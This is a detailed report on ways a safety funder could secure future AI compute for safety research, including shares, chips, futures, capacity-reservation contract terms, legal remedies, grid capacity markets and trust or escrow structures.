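Shares appeal to funders because their value might rise for the same reasons as the price of compute. If s were 10 and a funder's shares had also risen tenfold over three years, the two effects would cancel, and with g at 40 per cent the funder could buy 2.74 times as much compute as at the start. If the funder's investments had instead returned 10 per cent a year, it could buy just over a third as much compute as at the start.

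However, share prices track rents only loosely. Asianet Newsable reports that Nvidia's shares had fallen 7.6 per cent in the month when a16z published its figures on soaring rents, and that shares in companies renting out Nvidia's chips had fallen further. Investors were worried about those companies' debts and whether so much building would pay off. A share is a claim on many years of profits, so its price can fall when investors doubt those profits, even while the company's chips are fully rented out.

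The choice of shares also matters. A chip-maker gains when customers compete for its products. A neocloud, a company that mainly rents out GPUs, gains from high rents but may have borrowed heavily to buy the chips. A lab has to buy compute, so scarcity can raise its costs as well as its revenue. Holding a lab's shares also gives a safety funder a financial stake in the lab's success, which could make the funder reluctant to release the reserve in ways that embarrass or slow the lab.

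Shareholders also have to sell their shares before they can buy compute. The shares may help them pay a high price, but don't give them priority when chips run out. A mild form of this shortage has already happened. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that at one point in 2026 customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

### Chips

A funder who owns chips does not need to find a seller of chip time at crunch time. The formula gives a rough comparison between holding chips and holding money. On the illustrative inputs, $1 million of chips bought now will provide the same computing capacity in three years, if they keep working. The same sum held as money would then buy 3.65/s times that capacity, assuming that chip prices follow the price of compute. Chips therefore provide more capacity if s exceeds 3.65. This leaves out electricity,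 repairs and data-centre space, which count against chips, and any rent the chips earn before they are needed, which counts in their favour.

Ordering chips early may not even fix their price. According to Al Bayan's *ارتفاع كبير في أسعار خوادم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, companies such as Dell and Lenovo have been demanding 25 to 30 per cent more for AI servers, and sometimes 45 per cent, months after signing contracts. The buyers, which include large trading firms, have kept paying because they need the machines. A charity with a fixed budget would have to buy fewer servers if its supplier raised the price this way.

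The longer-term danger is obsolescence. Companies commonly spread the cost of a GPU evenly over six years in their accounts, a method called straight-line depreciation. A $30,000 chip then loses $5,000 of book value each year, leaving $15,000 after three years. This schedule is an accounting assumption, and a chip may keep running long after its book value reaches zero or lose most of its market value much sooner.

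Rents for Hopper chips rose, although in late 2025 many people expected the second outcome. Critics thought these rents would drop considerably as Blackwell chips arrived. a16z's *Charts of the Week* mentions the investor Michael Burry's doubts about whether customers would keep paying for older GPUs, and SemiAnalysis recalls financial analysts criticising any cloud company that used a six-year schedule. Even the A100, which is six years old, cost more to rent in October 2026 than in January, and the Russian report notes that the V100, nearly ten years old, can still run some medium-sized language models.

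This is good evidence that old chips stay useful during a shortage. It is weaker evidence about how long they last in general, because customers will take almost any working chip when new ones are hard to get. Usefulness during a shortage may be enough for a reserve, since people would mainly need its chips then.

A chip's age could still matter in a way that rents don't reflect. Tunguz claims that only Blackwell chips have enough memory for the longer inputs that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can handle. If the best models at crunch time need hardware that the reserve lacks, it might run older models cheaply but the best ones slowly or not at all. Researchers could still use the chips to train and study small models, so the loss would depend on the research they had planned.

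It is also hard to say what a stock of chips is worth from year to year. SemiAnalysis' *How to price a GPU loan* argues that lenders lack good tools for pricing the risk of GPUs and prefer deals in which a financially strong company has promised to rent them. Waters describes one such deal, in which banks were preparing to lend the neocloud CoreWeave $4.5 billion with GPUs in escrow as security, but were also reassured by a contract with Meta for the capacity. A reserve that kept its chips free for safety research would have no such contract to offer lenders.

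Finally, chips need a data centre with power to run them. World Journal reports that more and more Democratic lawmakers in the United States are proposing limits or pauses on data centre construction. A funder that stockpiled GPUs would be protected against a chip shortage, but it couldn't use them for research without a powered site.

### A contract for future capacity

Under a capacity reservation, a supplier agrees to provide a stated amount of compute during a stated period. The supplier must then find the chips, the power and the building. If the contract fixes the price, it also protects the reserve from a rise in compute rental prices.

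Buyers have been willing to pay for this protection. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that long contracts were not always cheaper than renting on demand, because some companies would pay more than the current rate to be sure of getting hardware. Mint reports that rising rental prices were pushing Indian companies into three-year contracts. By December, World Journal reports, other companies were trying to get rid of compute they had committed to. A reserve that had signed when prices peaked would also be overpaying, although it would still have the compute.

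The contract also depends on the supplier being able to honour it. According to Waters, CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yield about 18 per cent, compared with 4.93 per cent on government debt, so investors evidently see a serious risk that the company will not repay them in full. A customer who had reserved CoreWeave's chips for 2029 would run some of the same risk. If the company went bankrupt, its chips would probably stay in use, but perhaps for other customers.

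### Futures and options on the price of compute

A future is an agreement to trade something at a fixed price on a later date. When a cash-settled future expires, one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and a published index, and nobody delivers the thing itself.

The exchange operator CME Group has designed two such contracts, which track Silicon Data's indexes of H100 and B200 rental prices. According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, about a month of one chip's time, and buyers can choose expiry dates up to 36 months ahead. A reserve would need 3,072 contracts to match a year of GPU-hours on the 256-GPU cluster that CAIS runs.

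Suppose, using invented prices, that a funder buys one of these contracts at $5 an hour and the index stands at $15 when the contract expires. The funder receives $10 for each of the 730 hours, or $7,300. Added to the $3,650 it had planned to spend, that makes $10,950, enough to rent 730 hours at the new price. If the index had fallen to $2, the funder would have had to pay out $2,190 but could have rented the chips at $2 an hour, so its compute would still have cost $5 an hour.

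CME's contracts do not trade yet. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) set 5 October as the start date, subject to review by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. Campbell reports in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that approval did not come in time. CME's chief had already complained about the long review, pointing out that the prediction market Kalshi offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). The CFTC asked for public comment and received more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). According to Newcomer, it is still an open question whether compute is standardised enough to support a futures market. The review now runs to 8 January 2027.

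That date comes from a company announcement of 3 December 2026, *Perpetuals Technology Powers First Compute Futures Market on an EU-Regulated Trading Venue*. The new venue operates under a Cypriot licence and admits only professional members. Its futures settle in cash against four indexes of rental prices for reserved H100, H200, B200 and B300 capacity. Compute Desk (2026) builds these indexes from private deals. Neither company's announcement gives a trading volume, so it is unclear whether a reserve could buy thousands of contracts there without pushing up the price.

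An option would suit a reserve better than a future in one respect, because the buyer can lose no more than the fee paid at the start. The buyer still collects if the price goes above an agreed level. The holder of a future has to put up more cash if the price falls before the contract expires, so a slump like the one in November could drain a small fund years before crunch time. Liquid Compute has applied to open a US exchange for compute futures and options, according to Newcomer, but did not have approval in early November. Kalshi's bets work a little like options, but the one Semafor describes was about the B200's rental price that same week, and a reserve needs protection for years.

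Even a well-run futures market would give a reserve only limited protection. Because nobody can store compute, the price of a three-year future depends largely on what traders expect rents to be in three years. If they already expect a severe shortage, the future will already be expensive, and the reserve will gain only if the shortage is worse than they expected. Futures therefore favour buyers who give more weight to the prospect of crunch time than traders do, as many safety funders probably do.

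The index may also move differently from the reserve's actual costs. The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* points out that two clusters of identical chips can do different amounts of work if their networking and configuration differ. A three-year future on H100 rents might pay little if researchers needed a much newer chip by the time it settled. World Journal, again relaying TechCrunch, notes that index data come mostly from neoclouds, not from the giant cloud companies that account for most demand. If labs kept their best chips for themselves at crunch time, those chips would not appear in the rental data, and the index could understate the shortage.

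The most serious limit of a cash-settled future is that it pays out money rather than compute. In the example above, the funder ends up with $10,950, but a lab that needs every GPU for its next model may refuse to rent out 730 hours at $15, or at any price the funder could afford. The researchers would then have no compute, even though the future worked as designed.

A futures contract that delivered actual chip time would deal with this better. Srinivasan (2026) reports in *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* that Compute Desk will spend part of its new funding on technology for physical delivery. Such a contract would have to specify the chip, network, location and dates, and someone would have to verify that the seller had the machines.

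## What does a reserved-capacity contract guarantee?

A cash-settled future pays money when compute becomes scarce, while a capacity reservation obliges a supplier to provide the machines. But in the contracts that AI companies have made public, a supplier that fails to deliver mostly owes refunds and credits, and the customer's clearest right is to end the contract. These terms give a safety reserve little protection if the supplier has a very strong reason to use the chips for something else.

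### How buyers reserve compute today

Cloud companies sell reservations as short as a day. In 2025, the published terms of Amazon Web Services (AWS) let a customer book up to 64 GPU machines for one day to about six months, with a start date no more than eight weeks away. The customer paid in full when booking and could not cancel. A funder could buy such blocks at the first signs of crunch time, but only at that day's price and only if AWS still had some to sell.

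The big cloud providers also offer commitments of one or three years, but many of these guarantee only a discount. An AWS Savings Plan commits the customer to spend a certain amount per hour in return for lower prices, but AWS doesn't hold machines for the customer unless the customer also buys a capacity reservation. A funder with only a Savings Plan might reach crunch time with a discount but no guarantee that AWS will supply the chips.

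The largest buyers sign take-or-pay contracts, which make them pay for capacity whether or not they use it. Under the standard terms of the neocloud Nebius (2025), a customer orders a "committed volume" for a set period at a fixed price, "regardless of whether actual consumption is below the committed volume". The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026) describes a much bigger contract of this type. Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius up to about $17.39 billion for dedicated GPUs at a new data centre in New Jersey, with monthly bills until October 2031. About $6.96 billion of that, or 40 per cent, is payable up front, apparently in stages as Nebius gets the machines running.

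Nebius is using cash from the contract to help pay for the machines. Microsoft's $9.7 billion contract with another data-centre operator, IREN (2025), also includes a 20 per cent prepayment. TechInformed (2025) reports that IREN credits each instalment back only after the 24th month of service. These customers are helping to finance chips that the supplier has yet to install. A reserve buying a large block of compute for 2029 might have to do the same, and its money would be at risk until the chips arrived.

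Anthropic's prospectus gives an idea of how much a frontier lab commits in this way. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports from a draft that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay the difference. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives a later total of $900.9 billion in long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due through 2030. Other published totals fall in between. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that the totals come from different drafts and that some include spending that may never happen alongside firm commitments.

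None of these figures is an amount for safety research. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic manages compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. Its contracts require it to pay its suppliers but let it use the chips as it likes.

Even a customer with as much money as Anthropic can't always buy the capacity it wants. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needs. A safety funder doesn't compete for customers, which may help, but it would be a tiny buyer.

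### One contract, clause by clause

The chief executives of CoreWeave and OpenAI signed the companies' *Master Services Agreement* in May 2025, and it is public because CoreWeave had to file it with the US securities regulator. By September 2025, the companies' deals were worth up to about $22.4 billion, according to CoreWeave (2025).

The agreement sets general rules, and the companies put the amount of compute, the type of chip, the dates and the fees in separate, confidential order forms. OpenAI gets "exclusive use of a specified amount and type of compute configuration". CoreWeave may replace hardware with an equivalent if this causes no delay or loss of performance, but it needs OpenAI's consent to change the agreed specifications. This protects OpenAI from getting worse chips than it ordered, but gives it no right to better ones. A reserve that signs in 2026 for chips in 2029 would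 want the right to swap its GPU-hours for an equal amount of computation on newer hardware.

CoreWeave has few grounds for suspending OpenAI's service. It may do so to obey a legal order or a regulator, for maintenance both sides have agreed to, during a force majeure event, or when OpenAI fails to pay an undisputed bill. OpenAI generally owes nothing for the hours it loses. CoreWeave has more freedom under its December 2023 *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, which lets it suspend service at its own discretion, without liability, for emergency maintenance or to protect its network.

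Force majeure is an event outside a party's control that excuses it from performing. In OpenAI's contract, it covers unforeseeable events such as wars, pandemics, power cuts and government restrictions, if CoreWeave can't reasonably work around them. CoreWeave owes no compensation, but OpenAI stops paying for service it doesn't receive. After 30 consecutive days, OpenAI can cancel the affected order and recover any prepaid fees that CoreWeave hasn't earned. Meta's contract also lists strikes and regional power shortages. Some of these events would be more likely at crunch time, when a government might, for example, order providers to serve someone else first.

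Safety researchers have to pay more attention to acceptable-use rules than most customers do, because testing whether a model will write malicious software or help plan an attack can look like abuse from outside. If OpenAI uses the compute unlawfully or breaches CoreWeave's acceptable-use policy, CoreWeave can't terminate the contract and can only make OpenAI cover the resulting claims. Under Meta's contract, breaking the policy is a breach, and CoreWeave can terminate if the breach is material and Meta doesn't fix it.

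OpenAI can use the capacity to serve its own customers, but it may not lease or resell it unless CoreWeave agrees. It also needs CoreWeave's consent to transfer the contract, though CoreWeave may not unreasonably refuse. The main exceptions are transfers of the whole contract to an affiliate or as part of a merger or sale of the business. OpenAI would therefore have to ask CoreWeave before handing a fifth of these GPUs to an independent safety organisation. A lab that plans to do this should negotiate the right when it signs, because the supplier may have other uses for the chips by crunch time.

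Either company can terminate if the other becomes insolvent or commits a material breach and doesn't fix it in time. CoreWeave must then keep the service running for a transition period, normally at OpenAI's expense. The companies have blacked out the length of that period. For a safety reserve, this clause could be one of the most valuable in the contract, since a few extra months might cover a good part of crunch time.

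Microsoft's contract with Nebius is clearer about what happens when chips arrive late. According to a Nebius filing that Equibles reproduces, Microsoft can cancel a batch of GPUs if Nebius misses the delivery date, a grace period passes and Nebius has no alternative capacity to offer. The Energy Mag adds that Microsoft can instead receive service credits, usually reductions in later bills, and that the same remedies apply if the machines are down too often.

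The threat of cancellation works best when chips are plentiful, because the supplier would then struggle to find another customer. During a shortage, Nebius could rent the cancelled GPUs to someone else, probably at a higher price, while Microsoft waited for capacity from another supplier. Service credits are also a weak remedy for a reserve, because a discount on next year's compute would do little to help researchers who needed it this month.

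OpenAI negotiated its terms as one of CoreWeave's most important customers, and Microsoft has even more money to spend. A charity reserving a few hundred GPUs would probably have to accept terms closer to a provider's standard contract.

### Money or machines?

Suppose a reserve has prepaid $3 million for a million GPU-hours at $3 each (the figures are invented). At crunch time, the market price rises to $10 and the provider rents the chips to someone else. If the reserve can only get a refund, its $3 million now buys 300,000 GPU-hours. The provider collects $10 million from the new customer and returns $3 million to the reserve, so it gains $7 million by breaking the contract.

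Contract law is normally meant to give the customer more than this. The usual damages would include the extra cost of a replacement purchase, which lawyers call cover. The reserve would get another $7 million, enough to rent a million hours at the new price if it could find a seller, and the provider would gain nothing from the breach.

Companies can agree to exclude the cost of cover, which is the extra amount a customer pays to replace the promised capacity. Meta's contract with CoreWeave excludes it explicitly. If Meta terminates because of CoreWeave's breach, it gets back its prepaid fees for the rest of the term. If CoreWeave terminates because of Meta's breach, Meta must pay all the remaining fees, less whatever CoreWeave earns from the machines. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave doesn't list cover among the excluded losses, so OpenAI could argue that it is owed the price difference.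 Most claims are still capped, at an amount the companies have redacted.

The maximum doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, but under New York law, which governs both contracts, it is doubtful that this exception covers a provider that deliberately gives its customer's chips to a higher bidder. In *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), a software supplier had walked away from a contract for its own financial benefit. The state's highest court read a similar exception, for "willful acts", as covering only conduct meant to harm the other side, and it let the supplier keep the contract's limit on damages. A reserve's contract should therefore state that diverting the reserved chips for profit removes any limit.

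If a provider failed to deliver, a reserve would prefer a court order to hand over the machines to a payment of money. Such an order is called specific performance, and American courts treat it as an exception for cases where money would be inadequate. Neither CoreWeave contract has a published clause that entitles the customer to it. In *Van Wagner v. S & M Enterprises* (1986), New York's highest court refused to enforce a billboard lease this way, although no other billboard had the same location. The judges thought that the advertiser's loss could be calculated, and that the order would burden the building's owner far more than it would help the advertiser. A cloud provider could make the same argument about chips that had suddenly become very valuable.

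*Laclede Gas v. Amoco Oil* (1975) is a more hopeful case for the reserve. A federal appeals court applying Missouri law ordered Amoco to keep supplying Laclede with propane under a long-term contract. Propane was for sale elsewhere, but the energy crisis made it doubtful that Laclede could find another long-term supply. If GPUs were almost impossible to rent at crunch time, a judge might well order the provider to honor its contract for the same reason. But a lawsuit can easily last longer than the 12 months that Cotra suggests for crunch time, so the reserve would need an emergency injunction within days or weeks.

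The contract could improve the reserve's chances of receiving its compute. Both sides could agree in advance that money would be an inadequate remedy and that a court or arbitrator may order immediate delivery, although a judge would not have to accept this. They could also set the damages in advance. The reserve would want a sum larger than anything the provider could gain from a breach, but courts refuse to enforce a sum that is plainly out of proportion to the customer's likely loss. The reserve would have to argue that the loss of safety research would be very large and unusually hard to value, and both claims are true. These terms would not help much if the provider is insolvent.

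### Leasing out the reserve until it is needed

Cotra's idea of renting out chips until crunch time could work for reserved capacity too. Cloud companies already rent out spare machines as "spot" instances, at discounts of up to about 90 per cent, and can reclaim them when another customer will pay the full price. AWS normally gives the temporary user two minutes' warning, and Google and Microsoft may give only 30 seconds. People use these machines for jobs that they can stop and resume, such as a training run that saves its progress regularly.

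The discount at which the owner rents out the reserve is the cost of keeping the right of recall. Suppose a reserve the size of the 256-GPU cluster at CAIS has a contract price of $4 per GPU-hour, or about $9 million a year. If the owner rents out every hour at a 30 per cent discount, it recovers $6.3 million, so the right of recall costs $2.7 million a year. At a 70 per cent discount, the right costs $6.3 million a year. Any unsold hours add to the cost.

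A safety reserve could probably offer a much smaller discount than cloud providers do, because it doesn't need its chips back in two minutes. Anthropic already rents compute on similar terms. InterCapital reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access to two clusters, under a contract that runs to May 2029 but that either side can end on 90 days' notice. SpaceX can therefore earn full rent, or close to it, and still take its chips back in about three months. For a reserve, a 90-day wait would be slow if crunch time lasted six months, but tolerable if it lasted two years. The reserve could also rent out some chips that it can recall almost immediately and others that it can recall within a month or a quarter.

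The provider has to permit all this. Because the CoreWeave contracts forbid leasing without consent, the simplest solution might be to let the provider find the temporary customers. CoreWeave's deal with Nvidia is a partial precedent. According to Converge Digest (2025), CoreWeave can sell the capacity in a $6.3 billion order to its customers, and Nvidia buys whatever is left unsold until April 2032. But Nvidia gets chips only when nobody else wants them, while a safety reserve would need priority over other customers when demand is high.

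Recall also becomes harder to carry out as it becomes more useful. Suppose the market price in the example rises from $4 to $15 at crunch time. At a 30 per cent discount, the reserve's managers would earn $10.50 an hour on chips that cost them $4. To recall the chips, they would have to give up about $15 million a year in profit and evict a customer that might sue or complain to politicians. They would face the same sort of temptation as the lab that originally promised the compute. If the provider can reassign the machines by software as soon as the notice period ends, the customer at least can't keep them by refusing to leave.

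### Access to the models

A reserve with plenty of chips might still have no good model to run on them, and the chips alone could not provide thousands of copies of the best available AI researcher. Labs keep the weights of their best models secret and decide which data centres may run them. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, but the strongest of these have usually been behind the best closed models.

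Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (2026) recommends seeking commitments from compute providers and AI companies to rent out future compute and to give priority access to future frontier models. Both would be used for automated macrostrategy, which means using AI to work on big-picture questions such as how to govern new technologies or what rights digital beings should have. Forethought thinks that having AI do this well even three to six months sooner could matter a great deal, and that an organisation should be ready to spend far more than $100 million on inference.

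Forethought makes the suggestion in one line of a longer list and doesn't propose terms or name a company that might agree. The same two commitments would be just as useful for technical safety research, and they might be cheap for a lab. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* puts Anthropic's compute spending at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so $100 million would pay for less than two days of it.

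A promise of "priority access to future models" would bind the lab little more than OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge did. The table shows how a contract could make that promise more specific.

| Question | Loose wording | Tighter wording |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | The lab's latest public model | The most capable model that the lab's own researchers use |
| When? | As soon as practicable | Within 14 days of its first use inside the lab |
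| How much? | Reasonable priority | A fixed number of tokens a day, ahead of paying customers |
| At what price? | The current list price | The lowest price that any customer pays, up to a stated maximum |
| For what work? | Any use within the lab's normal policies | Named kinds of safety research, including attempts to make the model misbehave |
| With what access? | Text in, text out | Also further training, and a view of the model's internal activity |
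| Who can suspend it? | The lab, at its discretion | The lab for a stated security reason, with quick review by an outsider |

The first row may matter most. During Anthropic's pause in releasing new advanced models, outside researchers would have received no new advanced models under the loose wording, while Anthropic's staff might still have had better ones. A lab that expects a dangerous period may well release less, so a right to public models could lose its value during that period.

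The tighter wording creates security risks. Every extra group with access to an unreleased model gives someone another way to steal or misuse it, and researchers who study misbehaviour may need the lab to turn some safeguards off. A responsible lab would want to be able to refuse access. If it refuses, the contract could require it to offer a substitute, such as the previous model with more tokens, or supervised access on the lab's premises. An outside reviewer could decide whether the security reason was genuine. A judge would be slow to order a company to give access to a model it calls dangerous, so the reserve should not depend on court enforcement here.

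Where the model runs also matters. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so its models might run on a reserve's Nvidia GPUs. But the lab would have to trust the reserve's data centre to keep its weights secure. Most labs would probably prefer to keep the model on their own machines and sell tokens.

The reserve could then trade its chips for access by leasing its GPUs to a lab now, at a discount, in return for a daily allowance of tokens from the lab's best internal model at crunch time. A lab short of compute might accept, and Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that customer demand "exceeds available compute". If the lab broke its promise, the reserve would recall the chips. This gives the lab a reason to keep its promise that doesn't depend on a lawsuit, but only if the reserve is big enough for the loss to matter, and losing 256 GPUs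 would matter little to a lab that ran a million.

### Paying for availability

Electricity grids have had a similar problem for much longer. A plant that runs only on the few days of the year when demand peaks may not earn enough from selling electricity to stay open. Several American grid operators therefore run capacity markets, in which they pay plants in advance to be available, on top of what the plants earn from electricity, and fine them if they fail to run when called.

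A safety funder could buy compute the same way, by paying a neocloud a yearly fee to keep 256 GPUs recallable while the neocloud continues renting them to other customers. On the figures above, a fair fee would be between $2.7 million and $6.3 million. The funder would pay only for availability and wouldn't have to run a rental business. The neocloud would owe a large fine if it didn't deliver.

PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., has charged fines of this kind. For the year that included December 2022, it paid most plants $50 a day for each megawatt of capacity, or about $18,000 a year. The fine for failing in an emergency was roughly $3,000 for each missing megawatt-hour. Six hours of failure could therefore cost a plant its whole payment for the year.

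Temperatures fell very fast when Winter Storm Elliott hit on 23 December 2022. At the worst point, early on Christmas Eve, PJM had lost about 47,000 megawatts, nearly a quarter of its generating capacity. Gas plants accounted for about 70 per cent of the loss. Equipment froze at the plants. Wells froze too, so gas ran short just as people needed more for heating. PJM asked the public to save electricity and avoided blackouts, but utilities in Tennessee and the Carolinas had to use rolling blackouts.

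PJM charged about $1.8 billion to the plants that failed. Their owners complained to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, arguing among other things that PJM had handled the emergency badly, and some risked bankruptcy. In December 2023 the commission approved a settlement that cut the charges by about 32 per cent, to roughly $1.2 billion. A severe contractual penalty may be reduced when many suppliers owe it at once, because they have a common interest in fighting it and the authorities don't want to bankrupt companies that everyone will need next winter. At crunch time, a handful of cloud providers would have at least as much political influence.

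The larger problem was that the plants failed together. Suppose a reserve has equal contracts with ten suppliers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing at crunch time. If their failures are independent, the chance that half or more fail is about 0.16 per cent. If they would all fail from the same cause, it is 10 per cent. In both cases the reserve would receive 90 per cent of its compute on average, so the average does not show how likely a large shortfall is.

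Compute suppliers share many possible causes of failure. Most rent out Nvidia chips, and many of their data centres are in the same few regions and depend on the same grids. An export ban, a regional power shortage or a flaw in widely used software could affect several at once. Most importantly, labs would make the same tempting offers to all of them at crunch time. The CoreWeave contracts would excuse some of these failures as force majeure. PJM excuses very few, which is one reason its fines were so large.

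After the storm, PJM began crediting each plant for the power it is likely to provide in the riskiest hours. Gas plants now get less credit because they tend to fail together in cold weather. A safety reserve could count its contracts similarly. A thousand GPUs from a second neocloud on the same grid would count as fewer than a thousand, while a smaller number from a university or government laboratory on another grid, with different reasons to honor its contract, might count for more. The reserve could also recall some of its chips without warning once or twice a year and record how many it received.

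## Could a trustee or escrow agent keep the reserve out of a lab's reach?

A lab can put money, shares, chips and signed contracts beyond its own control by transferring them to a trustee or escrow agent, but it can't transfer a percentage of compute that it doesn't have yet. Even a carefully drafted trust would still need a cloud provider that stays in business and a lab willing to let researchers use its best models.

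No lab or funder has announced a trust of this kind for compute. Lawyers drafting one would have to reason from court cases about other assets, such as gold, theatre royalties and bitcoin-mining machines.

### What each of them can hold

Companies use escrow for cash, share certificates, signed documents and copies of software source code. A lab could place $50 million or a signed bill of sale for 1,000 chips in escrow, and instruct the agent to deliver it to a safety organisation on a set date.

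The escrow agent has a narrow job that doesn't include negotiating with cloud providers, replacing old chips or judging research proposals. If the lab and the safety organisation disagree about whether the condition has occurred, the agent will normally keep the asset until they settle, or ask a court to decide. Either could take up much of crunch time. Escrow therefore works best for a short wait and a condition nobody can dispute, such as a date.

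A trustee can do much more, because it owns the assets. It can sign contracts, hire staff, sell old chips and sue a supplier. Almost anything a person can own and transfer can go into a trust, including money, shares and chips. Contract rights can too, unless the contract forbids it or the transfer would make the other side's job much harder. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI requires CoreWeave's consent to a transfer, so it would be simpler for the trustee to sign the capacity contract itself.

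### Why a share of future compute is hard to put in trust

A trust can only hold property that already exists. In December 1927, an American investor named Brainard declared that he would hold his 1928 stock-trading profits in trust for his family. A federal appeals court decided in *Brainard v. Commissioner* (1937) that this declaration hadn't created a trust, because there were no profits yet. He had only promised to create one later, and his family couldn't have enforced that promise because they had given him nothing in return. A lab that declares a trust over a fifth of its 2029 compute would be in much the same position.

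Future income from an existing contract is different. The film producer Gabriel Pascal controlled a company that had the right to turn Shaw's play *Pygmalion* into a musical. In 1954, before anyone had written the musical, he gave his secretary a small percentage of his future profits from it. After he died and the show became *My Fair Lady*, New York's highest court upheld the gift in *Speelman v. Pascal* (1961). By analogy, a lab with a signed contract for 10,000 GPUs from 2028 to 2030 could probably put a fifth of its rights under that contract in trust today, if the supplier agreed. It could only promise to do the same with contracts it hasn't signed yet.

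The trustee must also be able to tell which assets belong to the trust. Customers of Goldcorp, a New Zealand dealer, paid for gold that the company said it was storing for them but never set aside for particular buyers. When Goldcorp failed, the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, ruled in 1994 that most of these customers owned no gold and that a bank with a claim on the company's assets had priority over them. American law gives more protection to someone who buys a share of an identified stock of identical goods. But "a fifth of our compute" doesn't identify a stock, since a lab's compute is spread over several suppliers and changes every month.

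A separate company could avoid much of this difficulty. The lab would transfer chips or a capacity contract to a new company, then give all the company's shares to the trustee. The trust would then hold specific, existing property, and the company could replace its chips and sign new contracts without changing the trust. The lab could also sign a contract to transfer a fifth of its new chips to the company every year. Those future transfers would still be a promise, but the company's directors would be responsible for enforcing it.

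The trust has to own the reserve company, because a lab that owned it might be able to replace its directors easily. When the American shopping-mall owner General Growth Properties filed for bankruptcy in 2009, it took many of its separately incorporated malls with it, although some had no urgent financial problems. It had replaced the independent managers of several malls shortly before filing. Lenders objected, but the judge allowed the filings to stand.

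### One trust, step by step

Suppose a lab wants to reserve 256 GPUs, the size of the CAIS cluster, for four years at $4 per GPU-hour. (The figures are invented.) That would cost about $9 million a year, or $36 million in all.

1. The lab pays $50 million to a professional trust company that does no other business with it. The deed states that the gift is irrevocable. The lab pays everything at the start, which leaves about $14 million for model access, staff and legal costs.
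2. The trustee sets up a company, and the company signs the capacity contract with a cloud provider. The lab isn't a party, so it has no right to cancel the contract, change it or use the chips.
3. The provider rents the GPUs to other customers until the company recalls them, and takes the rent off the company's bill. The company's rules forbid it to send a recall notice without the independent trustee's signature. The provider agrees to ignore instructions from anyone else, including the lab.
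4. The deed sets out the purpose, for example "research to make advanced AI systems safe", and the class of organisations that may use the compute. It also explicitly lets the trustee put most of the money into one contract, because trustees normally have a duty to spread their investments.
5. The deed names who can go to court if the trustee neglects the purpose. If the trust is a charity, the state attorney general can already do this. Attorneys general have many other things to do, so the deed could give the same right to two or three research organisations.
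6. When the recall comes, the provider moves its temporary customers off the machines, and the trustee allocates GPU-hours to the eligible researchers.

American tax law complicates this plan. A charitable trust funded by one lab would normally count as a private foundation, which generally has to spend about 5 per cent of its investment assets on its charitable purpose each year. Some of the reserve would therefore go to research before crunch time. The rules against self-dealing would matter more, because they forbid most sales and leases between a foundation and its main donor, even at a fair price. The trust probably couldn't buy tokens from the lab that funded it, or lease its GPUs to that lab in exchange for tokens, although the lab could provide tokens for free. A purpose trust that claimed no charitable tax benefits could avoid these rules, but the lab would lose its tax deduction.

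### Where the lab could still interfere

A lab could influence a trust by helping to choose its trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a trust the company set up in 2023 to elect some of its directors. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. According to a later Anthropic announcement, the trustees choose new members "in consultation with" the company. Consultation may help the trustees find competent people, but it also gives the lab a chance to discourage them from appointing someone stubborn. A compute trust could have longer terms and let only a court remove a trustee, but the trustees might still be lenient with the lab if they hoped it would give them more money.

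The lab might also try to change the deed. In many American states the person who creates a trust can revoke it unless the deed says otherwise, so the deed should state that the trust is irrevocable. The deed will also need a way to correct mistakes, but anyone with the power to amend it could use that power to weaken it. The drafters could give this power to an outsider, require a judge's approval for big changes, and rule out any change that returns assets to the lab.

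If the lab pays in yearly instalments, it can stop paying. American courts usually don't enforce a promise to make a gift, though some are more willing to enforce promises to charities. An instalment plan would also recreate the problem of time inconsistency, because the largest payments might fall due when the lab wanted the money for its next training run. Full payment at the start avoids this, but the reserve would be smaller than the lab might have promised over ten years.

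The lab's strongest remaining option is to refuse access to its models, though a separate access contract could make that harder. The lab could also place its model weights in escrow, as some software companies do with source code for customers who worry that the supplier will disappear. Those customers usually want a copy of a program they already use, but researchers using the reserve would want the newest model, so the lab would have to make a new deposit every few months. Each deposit would give thieves another target, and a lab could reasonably refuse escrow for that reason alone.

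### If the cloud provider becomes insolvent

Under American bankruptcy law, an insolvent company can keep operating while it decides which of its unfinished contracts to keep. It can reject the others with a judge's permission, which is usually given if the decision makes business sense. A provider that had promised GPUs at $4 an hour would have a strong business reason to reject the contract if the market price had risen to $10.

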